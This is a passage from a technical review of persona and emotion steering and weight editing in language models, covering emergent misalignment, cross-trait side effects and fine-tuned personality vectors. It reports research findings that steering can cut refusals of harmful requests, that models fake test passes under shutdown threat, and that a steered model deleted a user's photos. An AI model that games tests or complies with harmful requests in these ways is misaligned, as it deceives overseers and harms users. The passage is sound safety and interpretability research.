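In the second edit, Nadaf took three published models that LoRA training had made misaligned and removed the persona subspace from the trained change to their output matrices. Training had raised the misalignment margin by about 30, and the edit reversed at most 0.15 of that. The edit had little to remove because the subspace held only about 0.3% of the trained change. 12 directions out of 5,120 would hold about 0.2% by chance.

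Bad training could work by changing the inputs that reach the output matrices, whose original weights can already write along the persona direction. It evidently doesn't work by training the matrices to write along that direction. A change in inputs would also explain another of Nadaf's results, in which preventing the output matrices from learning anything along the subspace during training left misalignment at 26.6%, against 26.7% without the restriction.

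In the third edit, Nadaf removed all 12 directions (four from each of the three layers) from the six matrices of the original model, then repeated the extraction on the edited model. About 97% of the newly extracted persona lay inside the subspace that the edit was meant to clear.

The weights received no further training after the edit, so the persona did not re-form in them, although Nadaf describes it that way. The extraction reads activations, and the 91 matrices that Nadaf left unedited could still write to those activations along all 12 directions. If Nadaf had edited all 97 matrices, the component inside the cleared subspace would have been exactly zero. The 97% result therefore shows that the edit was incomplete, not that the persona can survive a complete edit.

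Nadaf also tested how strongly the edited model had to be steered before it became misaligned again. The threshold was the same as for the unedited model, and beyond it the margin rose about 21% faster. Nadaf concludes that the edit suppressed the persona without removing it. But this test would be unfair even to a perfect weight edit, because orthogonalization stops matrices from writing a direction, whereas steering adds the direction straight to the residual stream, where later layers can still read it. Blocking steering would require changing the matrices that read from the stream.

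The faster rise may be a side effect of the edit, because the edited layers can no longer dampen a steering vector by writing its negative.

The first and third edits also had no misaligned behaviour to remove, because both used the original model, which gave no misaligned answers in 400 replies to a standard set of questions. They resemble the pain experiment in this respect.

Nadaf acknowledges that these results all come from one model at one size, trained with LoRA adapters. Nadaf also found another set of eight directions that accounts for 17% of the change that bad training makes, about a hundred times the share expected by chance, but never tried removing these directions from a trained model. They would be a more natural target for an edit meant to undo the training.

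### Ablation in a larger model

In a second study, *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) removed a misalignment direction from a clearly misaligned model. They had trained all the weights of Qwen 2.5 32B on bad medical advice, after which 21.4% of its replies to general questions were misaligned. To find the direction, they subtracted the trained model's average activation on its own aligned replies from its average on its misaligned ones.

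Removing this direction at run time, in the band of layers where it had the most effect, lowered misalignment to 9.8% without making the replies less coherent. Removing a random direction left misalignment at about 22%. As a much stricter control, removing the corresponding direction taken from a model trained on insecure code didn't get rid of the misalignment either, so the effect depended on this model's own version of the persona.

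When Drake and Eberstadt removed the direction at every layer, misalignment fell from 9.8% to 3.1%. Of all these experiments, this comes closest to showing what full weight orthogonalization would do to a misaligned model, because removing the direction after every write is equivalent to the weight edit. But the replies also became less coherent. The percentages are out of all replies, and an incoherent reply can't count as misaligned, so some of the drop may reflect incoherence instead of better behaviour.

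Trying to remove a trait during training can increase misalignment. In the same study, Drake and Eberstadt steered the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B away from the persona while training it on bad medical advice. Misalignment roughly doubled, from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three training runs. With random steering directions, it was 15.5–19.4%.

Subtraction and projection affect training differently, which may explain why this result differs from Nadaf's success with projection. Suppose the bad data rewards a component of 5 along the persona direction, and steering subtracts 3 every time. The model can compensate by learning to write 8, and it still writes 8 once the steering stops. It can't compensate for projection, which erases whatever it writes along that direction. Drake and Eberstadt also trained with the persona direction projected out, which reduced misalignment.

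### Emotion directions against random ones

In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) tested how models read emotion in other people's words, not the models' own manner, but they used a better random control than most studies. They took eight emotion directions, including joy, anger and fear, from two small Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. They removed all eight at one middle layer while the models classified tweets as positive or negative.

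The eight directions span only seven dimensions, because the researchers measured each emotion against the average of the other seven. Removing a random seven-dimensional subspace as a control disturbs the model less than removing the emotion directions, because a random subspace usually contains little of the activation.

Khan and colleagues corrected for this by adjusting how much of the emotion component they removed from each text. For example, if the emotion subspace holds 4% of an activation's squared length and the random subspace holds 1%, removing half of the emotion component changes the activation by as much as removing all of the random one, because halving a length quarters its square. They repeated the comparison with 50 random subspaces.

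On the 600 test tweets, removing the emotion component lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 2.39 percentage points more than a random change of equal size did, or about 14 extra mistakes. For the larger model, the difference was 1.10 points, or about 7 extra mistakes. On film reviews, the differences were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

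The effect on tweets is probably real, but it is small considering how much information about sentiment the directions contain. A simple classifier given only the eight emotion scores could distinguish positive tweets from negative ones with about 89% accuracy in the smaller model and 91% in the larger one. The models therefore seem to have other ways of classifying sentiment. Because of the matching, the test removed only part of the emotion component, so it can't show what removing all of it would do. Worse performance at recognizing anger in tweets also doesn't imply that a model would express less anger itself.

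### What a null result can mean

If removing a trait direction doesn't change a model's behavior, we first need to check that the direction was actually removed. Tagliabue and colleagues measured this and trusted their weight edit more than the run-time versions that left most of the projection onto the direction in place. If the direction is gone and the behavior is still unchanged, there are several possible explanations, with very different implications for how deeply the trait is built into the model.

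Removing a trait direction may have no effect because the model did not have the trait. This is the most likely explanation for the 24 models that showed no change when their pain directions were removed. The original work on weight orthogonalization studied refusal, which is easier to test because chat models regularly refuse harmful requests and the change is obvious when they stop.

Denials of feeling are also suited to a removal test, since many chat models produce them readily. Qwen 2.5 32B denied having feelings in all eight test replies before it was trained for the button task, and in none afterwards. That training was ordinary fine-tuning, so the result shows that the denials can be removed but not that they depend on one direction. An informal project report on removing the denials describes clean success in only 4 of 18 models. This is weak evidence, and poorly extracted directions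 could explain many of the failures, but these models did at least have denials to remove.

Another possibility is that steering along the direction can change the model's behaviour even though the direction plays no part in producing that behaviour normally. The button experiment looks like an example. A strong push along the pain direction made the model delete photos, but it never deleted them in hostile conversations that activated the direction naturally. In such a case, removing the direction should have no effect on ordinary behaviour, however large the effects of steering. One way to check is to measure whether the behaviour varies with the direction's natural level from one conversation to the next. If it doesn't, successful steering is a poor reason to expect removal to work.

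Finally, the model may have another direction that produces the same behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt found that the misalignment directions from different kinds of bad training overlap little. After they corrected for the uneven spread of the model's activations, the directions from training on insecure code and on bad medical advice had a cosine similarity of 0.27, compared with 0.75–0.84 for directions from separate training runs on the same code. Removing the insecure-code persona may therefore leave the bad-medical-advice persona almost untouched, even though both lead to broadly misaligned replies.

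Nadaf's idea of extracting the persona again after the edit is a good way to look for a second route to the trait, if the edit completely removed the first direction. Anything the second extraction finds must then be perpendicular to that direction. If removing it too ends the behaviour, the trait had two routes. If the behaviour survives repeated rounds of extraction and removal, the trait is spread widely through the model, and removing one direction at a time is unlikely to work without serious damage.

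Of the traits in these experiments, emergent misalignment comes closest to the pattern expected of a deep trait. One direction could make Nadaf's model misaligned in 45% of its replies, yet removing the whole subspace from a trained model left almost two-thirds of the misalignment. However, incomplete removal would produce the same pattern. Misalignment fell to 3.1% in Drake and Eberstadt's model, which suggests that removal at every layer eliminates much of the misalignment that partial removal leaves. These experiments still lack a full weight edit on a misaligned model, scored on the replies that remain coherent.

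## Effects on other traits and abilities

An edit that makes a model gloomier may also make it ruder, more anxious or quicker to refuse requests. A cross-trait effect is a change in one trait caused by an intervention aimed at another. All the experiments in this section steer a running model rather than editing its weights.

### How overlapping directions interfere

If two trait directions of length 1, $r$ for gloom and $s$ for anxiety, have a cosine similarity of 0.5, steering by 4 along $r$ also changes the projection onto $s$ by 4 × 0.5 = 2. The model moves half as far towards anxiety as towards gloom, even though the steering targeted only gloom.

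Removing a direction usually has a smaller effect on other traits. Suppose the unit vectors for anxiety, $s$, and gloom, $r$, have a cosine of 0.5. An activation of $4s$ then has a projection of 4 onto anxiety and 2 onto gloom. Deleting the gloom component subtracts $2r$, which lowers the projection onto anxiety by 2 × 0.5 = 1. This removes a quarter of the anxiety, compared with the half that the cosine might suggest. The loss is larger if the activation also contains a lot of gloom that doesn't come from its anxiety component.

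An editor can cancel the side effect of adding $r$ by also subtracting a multiple of $s$. Adding $5.33r - 2.67s$ raises the projection onto gloom by 4 and leaves the projection onto anxiety unchanged. This combined vector has length 4.62, so it disturbs the model about 15% more than adding $4r$ alone, for the same amount of gloom. If the cosine between $r$ and $s$ were 0.78, the length would be 6.4.

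A more common approach is to make the directions orthogonal before using them. The symmetric version turns $r$ and $s$ away from each other by equal amounts until they are 90 degrees apart. However, each new direction still overlaps with the other's original. The new gloom direction has a cosine of 0.26 with the original anxiety direction, so a push of 4 moves the original anxiety reading by about 1.

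### Five traits that move together

Most steering studies measure only the trait they target. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) steered Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B on each of the Big Five traits in turn and measured all five. They steered towards the trait and then away from it with equal strength, asked interview-style personality questions, and had GPT-4o-mini score the replies from 1 to 5. The effect on each measured trait is the difference between its scores in the two directions, so it can't exceed 4.

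They did this with the original directions and with five adjusted sets. The mildest adjustment removes half the overlap between pairs of directions whose cosine is above 0.5, and the strictest makes all five directions orthogonal. Each cell in the table gives the effect on the intended trait, then the largest effect on any other trait.

| Steered trait | Llama, original | Llama, orthogonal | Ministral, original | Ministral, orthogonal |
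|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1; neuroticism −3.5 | 2.9; neuroticism −3.0 | 3.3; agreeableness 3.3 | 3.1; agreeableness 2.8 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9; neuroticism −2.9 | 2.9; agreeableness 2.6 | 2.2; neuroticism −2.0 | 2.4; agreeableness 2.0 |
| Extraversion | 3.0; neuroticism −3.1 | 3.0; neuroticism −2.5 | 3.1; agreeableness 3.3 | 3.3; agreeableness 3.0 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3; conscientiousness 2.8 | 3.7; neuroticism −3.1 | 2.7; neuroticism −3.3 | 2.8; neuroticism −2.3 |
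| Neuroticism | 3.1; agreeableness −3.1 | 3.2; agreeableness −3.1 | 0.7; extraversion −1.2 | 0.1; extraversion −1.1 |

With the original directions, the largest side effect is typically as big as the intended effect. In Llama, both average 3.1. Making the directions orthogonal lowers the average largest side effect only from 3.1 to 2.9 in Llama and from 2.6 to 2.2 in Ministral.

One of the other adjustments, which the paper calls soft, produced directions with the same zero overlap as the strictest one, making it an accidental repeat. The two sets of Llama results differ by up to 0.25, so a change of 0.5 in the table is probably real, while a change of 0.2 may be noise.

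Steering Llama towards openness with the orthogonal directions also raised extraversion by 3.0, agreeableness by 2.7 and conscientiousness by 1.9, and lowered neuroticism by 3.0. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that the model is moving along a broad social axis instead of changing one trait. The judge may instead be giving any warm, fluent reply high marks for everything except neuroticism. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations because the same judge scored all five traits.

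They also report that orthogonal directions make the writing worse. For openness, fluency scores (out of 5) fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when steering towards the trait, and from 3.8 to 2.8 when steering away. But the higher scores come from an earlier paper, *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the steering method. Fluency also fell by about the same amount with the mildest adjustment, which removes half of a few overlaps, as with the strictest. If orthogonality caused the damage, the mildest adjustment should have caused less. Different test conditions in the two papers could explain the drop better.

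One set of adjusted directions, made orthogonal one after another, failed. Steering Llama towards conscientiousness lowered that trait by 3.0, and steering it towards extraversion lowered extraversion by 3.1. The paper attributes the failure to the order of the steps, but it also reports that the adjusted directions kept between −1.00 and 0.63 of the original signal. A value of −1.00 means that a direction was exactly reversed. Standard software for this calculation can return either sign, so much of the failure may be an easily corrected sign error.

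### Why orthogonal directions can still interfere

Two trait vectors that are orthogonal when added to the residual stream can still produce similar behaviour, because the later layers are nonlinear. *PersonaManifold* (2026) argues, based on about 2,000 personas in three models, that personas lie on a curved surface in activation space. If so, a straight-line change that starts out along one trait can end up altering several, so the angles between trait vectors are a poor guide to how traits combine.

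Steering one trait can also change another through the text the model writes. A model steered to be more sociable writes friendlier sentences, and every later token depends on those sentences. *Emotion steering moves cheat*, an informal post that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected as LLM-assisted writing, reports an experiment with Gemma 2 2B in which a direction for acting with authorisation was made exactly orthogonal to "calm". Going from negative to positive steering moved the replies' activations by 7.2 along the authorisation direction, as intended, but also by 3.4 along "calm". Because the steering vector had no component along "calm", the shift must have arisen as the model processed the vector and wrote its reply.

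Traits also overlap in the behaviour people use to judge them. For example, offering to introduce a lonely colleague to some friends counts as both agreeable and extraverted. An intervention that makes this offer more likely will raise both scores, regardless of the angle between the two trait vectors.

### Does PERSONA disagree?

Feng and colleagues describe the trait vectors in *PERSONA* as approximately orthogonal and causally independent, but their own measurements don't fit the claim of orthogonality well. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the cosine is 0.75 between "calm" and "dependable", 0.64 between "outgoing" and "careless", and −0.71 between "calm" and "careless". Random directions in a space of that size would have cosines of about 0.02.

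The overlaps in the interference study were probably about as large. Removing every overlap above 0.5 left only 63% of the most affected direction, as much as removing a single overlap of 0.78 would leave (√(1 − 0.78²) = 0.63). The two papers therefore seem to describe similar geometry in different terms.

The same ambiguity affects other claims that traits are nearly orthogonal. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.09 between Big Five vectors in Llama 3.1 8B. If that average keeps the signs, positive and negative cosines could cancel out even when the vectors overlap a lot. For example, if four traits all had cosines of 0.5 with one another and −0.5 with neuroticism, the average over the ten pairs would be 0.1, although no pair would be close to orthogonal.

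*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* uses effective rank, which measures how evenly a set of vectors fills the available dimensions. Big Five and Myers–Briggs vectors reached 97–99% of the maximum, compared with 85% for an improvised list of traits. But a high score doesn't rule out overlap between two traits, since on the standard definition, five vectors that include one pair with a cosine of 0.5 would still score nearly 99%. The study does partly support the interference result, because making its vectors orthogonal hardly changed the models' behaviour.

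The two main papers differ in how much steering one trait changed the model's behaviour on others. Feng and colleagues held "outgoing" steering at a strength of 1 and varied "compassionate" from −1 to 2. Agreeableness rose from 85 to 98 out of 100, while extraversion rose by only 2 points. In the interference study, steering Llama along its orthogonal agreeableness direction moved agreeableness by 3.7 and extraversion by 2.4. When Feng and colleagues steered only along "nervous", nervousness rose by 84 points and carelessness by 15, or 18% as much. The nearest comparison in Llama is steering along neuroticism, which lowered conscientiousness by 77% as much as it raised neuroticism.

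The two studies use different models, judges and questions, and may also use different steering strengths. The interference study uses the highest strength that keeps average fluency above 3.5 out of 5. Once the intended trait is near the end of its scale, stronger steering can only increase the side effects, so they look larger relative to the intended change. Testing one study's steered models with the other study's questions would show how much of the difference in results comes from measurement.

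The papers also define independence differently. For Bhandari and colleagues, traits are independent if steering one doesn't change the others. Feng and colleagues accept small, predictable side effects. In their test, "inventive" raised carelessness by 0.7, "nervous" raised it by 7.7, and adding both vectors raised it by 8.4, exactly the sum. Someone editing a model could plan for such side effects or cancel them with a second vector. But this test and the one with "compassionate" cover only a few of the ten traits, and neither includes "calm" or "dependable", the two that overlap most.

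### Mood, refusal and the word "sorry"

Side effects can affect much more than personality. For example, the pain direction made models choose to delete a user's photos. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that changing a model's mood also changes how often it refuses requests. They extracted directions for 27 emotions from labelled texts and asked the model to rate each emotion word for valence (pleasantness) and arousal (intensity). They then fitted an axis to each set of ratings and steered the model along each axis at every layer and token.

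More arousal made Llama 3.1 8B more compliant. It normally refused 86.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, but refused 59.5% at an arousal strength of +0.3 and 93.5% at −0.3. Nine random directions had almost no effect. Valence also changed refusal, but less consistently across tests.

The largest changes came from stronger steering. At +0.45, refusals on HarmBench fell to 5%, and at −0.45, refusals on XSTest, a test of excessive caution, rose from 8% to 86%. But at that strength, arousal steering made 29–71% of the output abnormal. At strengths up to 0.2, less than 2% of the output was abnormal, but the effects were modest. A strength of 0.1 changed refusals on HarmBench by only about 4 points in either direction. The larger Qwen 3 14B provides better evidence, because its refusal rate ranged from 67.0% to 95.5% with less than 1% abnormal output.

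Steering arousal also affected sycophancy. On questions about politics, Llama sided with the user's stated opinion 78% of the time without steering, 61% with low arousal and 84% with high arousal. Under mild steering, mathematics scores stayed within 1 point of the unsteered model's at strengths up to 0.1, and instruction-following scores stayed within 2 points at strengths up to 0.2. Stronger persona steering has lowered scores by more than that on some benchmarks.

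Sun and colleagues explain the effect on refusal through word probabilities. Llama starts 77% of its refusals with "I can't" and often starts helpful replies with "Here". If the direction for a mood such as sadness points towards words like "sorry" and away from words like "Here", a sad model will tend to begin with an apology and continue with a refusal, even if it has become no more cautious. In support of this, high arousal lowered the probability of a typical refusal word at the start of a reply from 89.6% to 65.4%, and the refusal rate fell by almost the same amount.

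In another test, freezing the scores of 21 typical words at their values for the first token of the reply reduced refusals from 86.5% to 26.0%, whereas freezing 21 random words changed nothing. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because "I" has a very high score before a refusal, and keeping it high at every later position could garble the sentence. Random words already have low scores, so freezing them is harmless.

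The positions of the words also cast doubt on word probabilities as the explanation for the effect on refusal. By the paper's average positions, refusal and compliance words differ about three times as much in valence as in arousal, so valence should have had the stronger effect. But the angle the paper reports between the two groups implies the reverse, so the average positions and the angle can't both be right. Sun and colleagues don't claim that word probabilities are the only mechanism.

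Personality steering can also affect refusal. Feng and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 7B harmful requests, and it answered unsafely 25.3% of the time without steering. The rate rose to 29.8% with "inventive" and 29.1% with "careless", and fell to 21.1% with "nervous" and 20.5% with "consistent". Chance could account for part of these differences. The rate was 25.9% with "self-interested", but that vector had barely made the model self-interested.

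A trait that sounds safe can also make a model less safe. *Persona Non Grata* found that in Llama 3.1 8B, conscientiousness points away from refusal more strongly than any other Big Five trait. Editing the model to be more diligent might therefore make it easier to misuse. The paper treats this as specific to Llama, and steering Qwen toward "dependable" had almost no effect on unsafe answers.

### Less sycophancy from an unrelated vector

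Cross-trait effects can be useful. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B with ready-made vectors for the roles of skeptic, devil's advocate and judge. They compared these vectors, which were extracted without examples of sycophancy, with one built specifically to target sycophancy from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. The test used 300 philosophy questions in which the user first states an opinion, each shown with its two answers in both orders.

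The measure was the log-probability of agreeing with the user minus the log-probability of disagreeing. On average, the role vectors reduced this difference 68% as much as the purpose-made vector did in Gemma, and 98% as much in Qwen. The skeptic vector lowered the rate of agreement in Gemma's answers by 9.6 percentage points, compared with 8.9 for the purpose-made vector.

Overlap between the vectors can't explain this. The cosine between each role vector and the sycophancy vector was at most 0.17 in absolute value. Since the pushes were equally long, the part of a role push that lay along the sycophancy vector was at most 17% as long as the push made with the sycophancy vector itself. In Gemma the cosines for these roles were zero or slightly positive, so overlap alone should have left sycophancy unchanged or slightly increased it. Two nearly perpendicular pushes had similar effects on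 behaviour, so a low cosine between a mood vector and a refusal vector, for example, doesn't rule out a strong side effect on refusal.

The 98% figure for Qwen makes the effect look more specific to the role vectors than it is. Ten random vectors of the same length also reduced Qwen's sycophancy on average, and the role vectors' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond theirs, compared with 2.5 to 3.8 in Gemma.

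A role's name didn't reliably predict its effect on sycophancy. Steering towards "peacekeeper", "pacifist" or "collaborator" didn't consistently make the models more sycophantic. Steering towards "scientist" and "contrarian" reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen it was steering away from them that reduced it. In a small check, Qwen still answered correctly on all 16 true and false factual claims when steered with the skeptic and judge vectors, so these vectors didn't make it contradict everything.

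### Political answers and cheating

Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, in *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, gave emotion-steered models the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that matches voters with parties. Positive emotions moved Mistral 7B's answers on individual policies to the left, and negative emotions moved them to the right. The shifts were too small or too scattered to change the ranking of parties in any of the 84 steered conditions. Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B could hardly show an effect, because they gave fixed answers to 89% and 95% of the statements, respectively.

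Cheerful steering may simply make a model more likely to agree with any statement. If agreement more often counts as left-wing on this questionnaire, the model will appear to move left even if its politics have not changed. Rewording each statement as its opposite would test this.

Emotion steering can also affect whether a model cheats. Anthropic found that "desperate" steering made Claude cheat more, while "calm" steering made it cheat less. When the researchers reduced "calm", the cheating came with outbursts in capital letters, The Decoder reports.

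*Emotion steering moves cheat* tried something similar on a Gemma 2 2B model that hadn't been trained to cheat. The model was on its last attempt at an impossible test, under threat of shutdown, and could fake a pass by setting a variable. It did so 26% of the time without steering, 44% when steered towards "calm" and "confident" together, and 4% when steered away from them. Steering with "calm" alone made little difference.

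Results on the other tasks weaken the case that this is a strong effect of mood. When the shortcut was to copy an answer from a file, the model cheated 46% of the time without steering, 8% when steered towards calm and confidence, and 0% when steered away from them. Because steering in either direction reduced cheating, the vector is probably disturbing the model in a general way. Two judge models also agreed only moderately on what counted as cheating. The post is weak evidence that any particular mood encourages cheating, but it shows that an effect measured on one task may reverse on another.

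### Why a permanent edit may be worse

Sun and colleagues added their vectors at every token, as did Kelkar and colleagues, so biases that store the same vectors would have the same side effects. Sun and colleagues steered at every layer, so matching their method would take a bias in each one. The interference study's results are harder to apply to weight edits because its choice of layer depends partly on the prompt, and a fixed edit can't change layers between prompts.

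Amplifying a direction in the weight matrices has a less predictable side effect than adding a bias. Suppose an edit doubles a layer's output along the gloom direction, which has a cosine of 0.5 with the anxiety direction. If the layer's output along gloom is 2.2 on one text and −2.2 on another, the edit adds 1.1 to anxiety on the first and subtracts 1.1 on the second. These changes cancel in an average over both texts, so the average would show no effect on anxiety even though the edit changed it on each text.

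A permanent edit also harms more kinds of tasks. People usually want a personality in conversation, but the edit acts just as strongly when the model translates a contract, writes code, or answers or refuses a dangerous request. Nobody can weaken it for those tasks, so the developer has to choose one strength that is acceptable for all of them. By contrast, the version of *PERSONA* that sets new strengths before each reply increased "dependable" on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.66.

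A fixed model is easier to test because there is only one version to check. MopeyMule's gloom is presumably low in both valence and arousal, so, based on the results of Sun and colleagues, it should refuse harmless requests more often than the original Llama 3 does. Perky Pat, which has the opposite edit, should refuse them less often. Both models are public, so a standard refusal test could check these predictions.

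## Trained weight changes as a comparison

Fine-tuning also adds a trait by changing a model's weights, but nobody picks a direction beforehand. Comparing trained changes with computed ones helps to separate two possible weaknesses of edits like MopeyMule's, their permanence and their reliance on a single direction.

### Weight differences and their arithmetic

Subtracting a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights gives a weight difference, with one number for every weight. Researchers can multiply it by a strength $\alpha$ and add it back:

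$$\phi = \theta_{\text{trained}} - \theta_{\text{original}}, \qquad \theta' = \theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\phi$$

A strength of 1 recovers the fine-tuned model, 0.5 goes halfway, 2 goes twice as far, and −1 subtracts the difference. Perky Pat likewise uses a strength of −1, but it subtracts MopeyMule's edit, which was computed rather than trained. One model can combine the differences for several traits. Once training has produced the differences, scaling and combining them requires no more training.

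Weight orthogonalization changes each output matrix by $-rr^\top W$, so everything it removes from a layer's output lies along $r$. Fine-tuning can change every matrix differently, including the ones that read from the residual stream. Many researchers limit it to a LoRA adapter, a small trained change made up of a few simple input-to-output patterns per matrix. The number of patterns is the adapter's rank. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that even a small rank-8 adapter for Qwen 2.5 1.5B takes 9.2 million numbers, compared with 0.04 million for one constant steering vector per layer.

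The effect of a trained weight change can depend on the input $x$, unlike that of a stored steering vector. A change of the form $uk^\top$ adds $u$ in proportion to $k^\top x$, which could be large for a chat and close to zero for a maths problem.

Doubling a weight difference doesn't exactly double its effect, because layers feed into one another. Take two matrices in a row, with trained changes $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, and ignore everything between them:

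$$(W_2+\alpha\Delta_2)(W_1+\alpha\Delta_1) = W_2W_1 + \alpha\,(W_2\Delta_1+\Delta_2W_1) + \alpha^2\,\Delta_2\Delta_1$$

The last term keeps its sign when $\alpha$ changes sign, so adding and subtracting the difference do not change the product by equal amounts. For example, if both matrices are the number 1 and both changes are 0.2, adding the difference raises the product by 0.44, from 1 to 1.44, but subtracting it lowers the product by only 0.36, to 0.64.

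### Ten personalities from one model

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B ten times, once for the high and once for the low version of each Big Five trait, using 10,000 dialogues each time. Each run took about 40 minutes on two A100 graphics processors, so avoiding training doesn't save much for a model of this size. To score a model, they told it to imagine being a real person, asked it interview questions, and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings.

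The table shows the original model's score on each trait and its score after adding or subtracting that trait's high or low vector at full strength.

| Trait | Original | High added | Low added | High subtracted | Low subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 5.00 | 2.06 | 2.28 | 3.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 4.89 | 2.02 | 2.76 | 3.22 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 4.48 | 1.95 | 1.35 | 2.75 |
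| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.69 | 1.33 | 2.60 | 3.60 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 4.38 | 2.20 | 1.30 | 1.75 |

Adding a vector always moved the score in the intended direction. Between strengths of 0.1 and 2.0, scores and strength had correlations above 0.9, and agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9. At strength 1, the disagreeable model wrote that it was only interested in people who could help it. At strength 2, it called the reader a pawn and promised to throw them away like trash. Performance on an instruction-following test stayed stable across all these strengths.

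Combining traits worked less well. The researchers merged five vectors at a time, one per trait, in all 32 combinations of high and low. The correlation between the intended setting and the score fell to 0.58 on average. Deleting a random half of each vector's entries and doubling the rest raised it to 0.65, but listing adjectives in a prompt reached 0.83. Sun, Baek and Kim attribute the drop to interference between overlapping vectors. Interference is probably part of the cause, but they also had to keep each strength at or below 0.4, because instruction-following suffered once the strengths added up to more than 2. The correlation would be lower over such a narrow range even without interference, since the same noise obscures a smaller effect.

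The vectors also work in other models fine-tuned from the same original. A model trained to play Beethoven scored 2.4 for extraversion, and 3.9 with the high-extraversion vector added. When asked whether it was ever shy, the model recalled a lonely childhood before the vector was added and answered that it was a genius afterward. Although the vector came from English dialogues, it raised extraversion from 3.15 to 4.44 in a Korean model and from 2.25 to 3.75 in a Chinese one. The low-extraversion vector lowered their scores by only 0.15 and 0.12. For the Korean and Beethoven models, the researchers also scaled the weight changes from the model's own training by 0.6 and the personality vector by 1.4, so the merged models lost some of their specialisation. The vectors would not transfer between Llama and Qwen, because the two models' weights don't correspond.

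The fine-tuned models' activations barely differed from the original model's on mathematics problems, but differed more in the later layers on personality questions. We would expect this if the models had learned to keep their activations on mathematics nearly unchanged, which a stored steering vector can't do. However, the comparison used cosine similarity, which isn't very sensitive. Adding a perpendicular vector a tenth as long as the activation would still leave a similarity of 0.995.

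### Why subtraction removed more than the trait

Subtracting a low-trait vector should raise the trait. Sun, Baek and Kim write that it did, but in their results every score fell below the original, whichever vector they subtracted. The models had also started to answer interview questions with disclaimers about being an AI without feelings. A judge has little reason to give such a reply a high score for any trait, including neuroticism.

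The likely cause is that all ten training sets consist of dialogues in which people talk about themselves, so every vector pushes the model toward chatting like a person as well as toward, say, introversion. All ten vectors overlap, with cosines above 0.3, including those for opposite ends of the same trait. Subtracting any of them makes the model less likely to talk like a person.

The table allows a rough estimate of how much of the loss depends on the trait. For extraversion, subtracting the high vector lowered the score by 1.45 points and subtracting the low one lowered it by 0.05. The average of the two, 0.75, is the loss that doesn't depend on the trait, and half the gap between them, 0.70, is the part that does. Averaged over the five traits, the general loss is 1.0 and the trait-specific loss is 0.45. So the vectors carry the trait, as the researchers argue, but subtracting them mostly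 removes something other than the trait.

A simple remedy, in principle, is to subtract the low vector from the high one, which cancels the part they share. If the high vector is $s + d$ and the low vector is $s - d$, where $s$ is the shared part, then half their difference is $d$. This is the same difference of means, applied to weights instead of activations. The paper doesn't report testing it.

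### Adapters that do run backwards

*Persona Cartography* (2026) built the contrast into the training. For each of six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, the researchers trained ten adapters, one to amplify and one to suppress each Big Five trait. A teacher model wrote two answers to each question, one with the trait and one without it, and the student model was trained to prefer the answer that matched the adapter's purpose. The student therefore learned nothing from any style the two answers shared. A second stage trained the student on its own reflections and conversations in character.

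Each amplifier points partly away from the matching suppressor in weight space. Multiplying a neuroticism amplifier by −1 had much the same effect as applying a neuroticism suppressor. Each adapter's target trait rose or fell fairly steadily with the adapter's strength.

*Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), an unpublished follow-up draft covering many more traits, supports the idea that paired answers make the difference. It describes 134 adapters for Qwen 3.5 4B, each trained on one personality adjective. After the stage with paired answers, adapters for opposite ends of a trait had an average cosine of −0.08. The differences learned in the second stage, where the model imitates its own transcripts, had a cosine of +0.12. These second-stage differences also shared a single direction that made up 15% of each adapter's squared size. Adding that direction alone turned ordinary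 advice into first-person, in-character talk. The direction looks a lot like the shared part that interfered with subtracting personality vectors.

The two projects disagree about whether mixtures are additive. *Persona Cartography* describes combined adapters as approximately additive. In the follow-up, mixtures differed from the additive prediction by a median of 53% of the prediction's size, 2.5 times what noise in the judge could explain. The projects used different models and may also have used different standards for additivity. When the first team combined a conscientiousness suppressor with an extraversion amplifier in Llama, those two traits changed as expected, but the other three were harder to predict.

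Moderate adapter strengths did little harm to scores on capability tests. With five adapters in Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU scores were more likely to drop once the strengths added up to more than about 2, which is also the limit for personality vectors in that model. In larger models, the total could go higher before drops became more likely.

The adapters still worked at rank 1, which is the most useful result for computed edits. At that rank, the change to each matrix has the form $uk^\top$, as it does in weight orthogonalization, so a trained trait apparently doesn't need many dimensions in each matrix. Training still has an advantage because it can choose a different $u$ and $k$ for every matrix based on the resulting replies, while the computed edit uses the same $r$ everywhere.

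### Calmer models, and what made them calmer

*Persona Cartography* also tested its adapters on unwanted behaviour. Gemma 3 27B becomes frantic when it can't solve a problem. One transcript ends, "The Puzzle is Flawed!!!! Help. I am tired." Over eight turns of impossible problems, the neuroticism suppressor made the model less frustrated and the amplifier made it more so.

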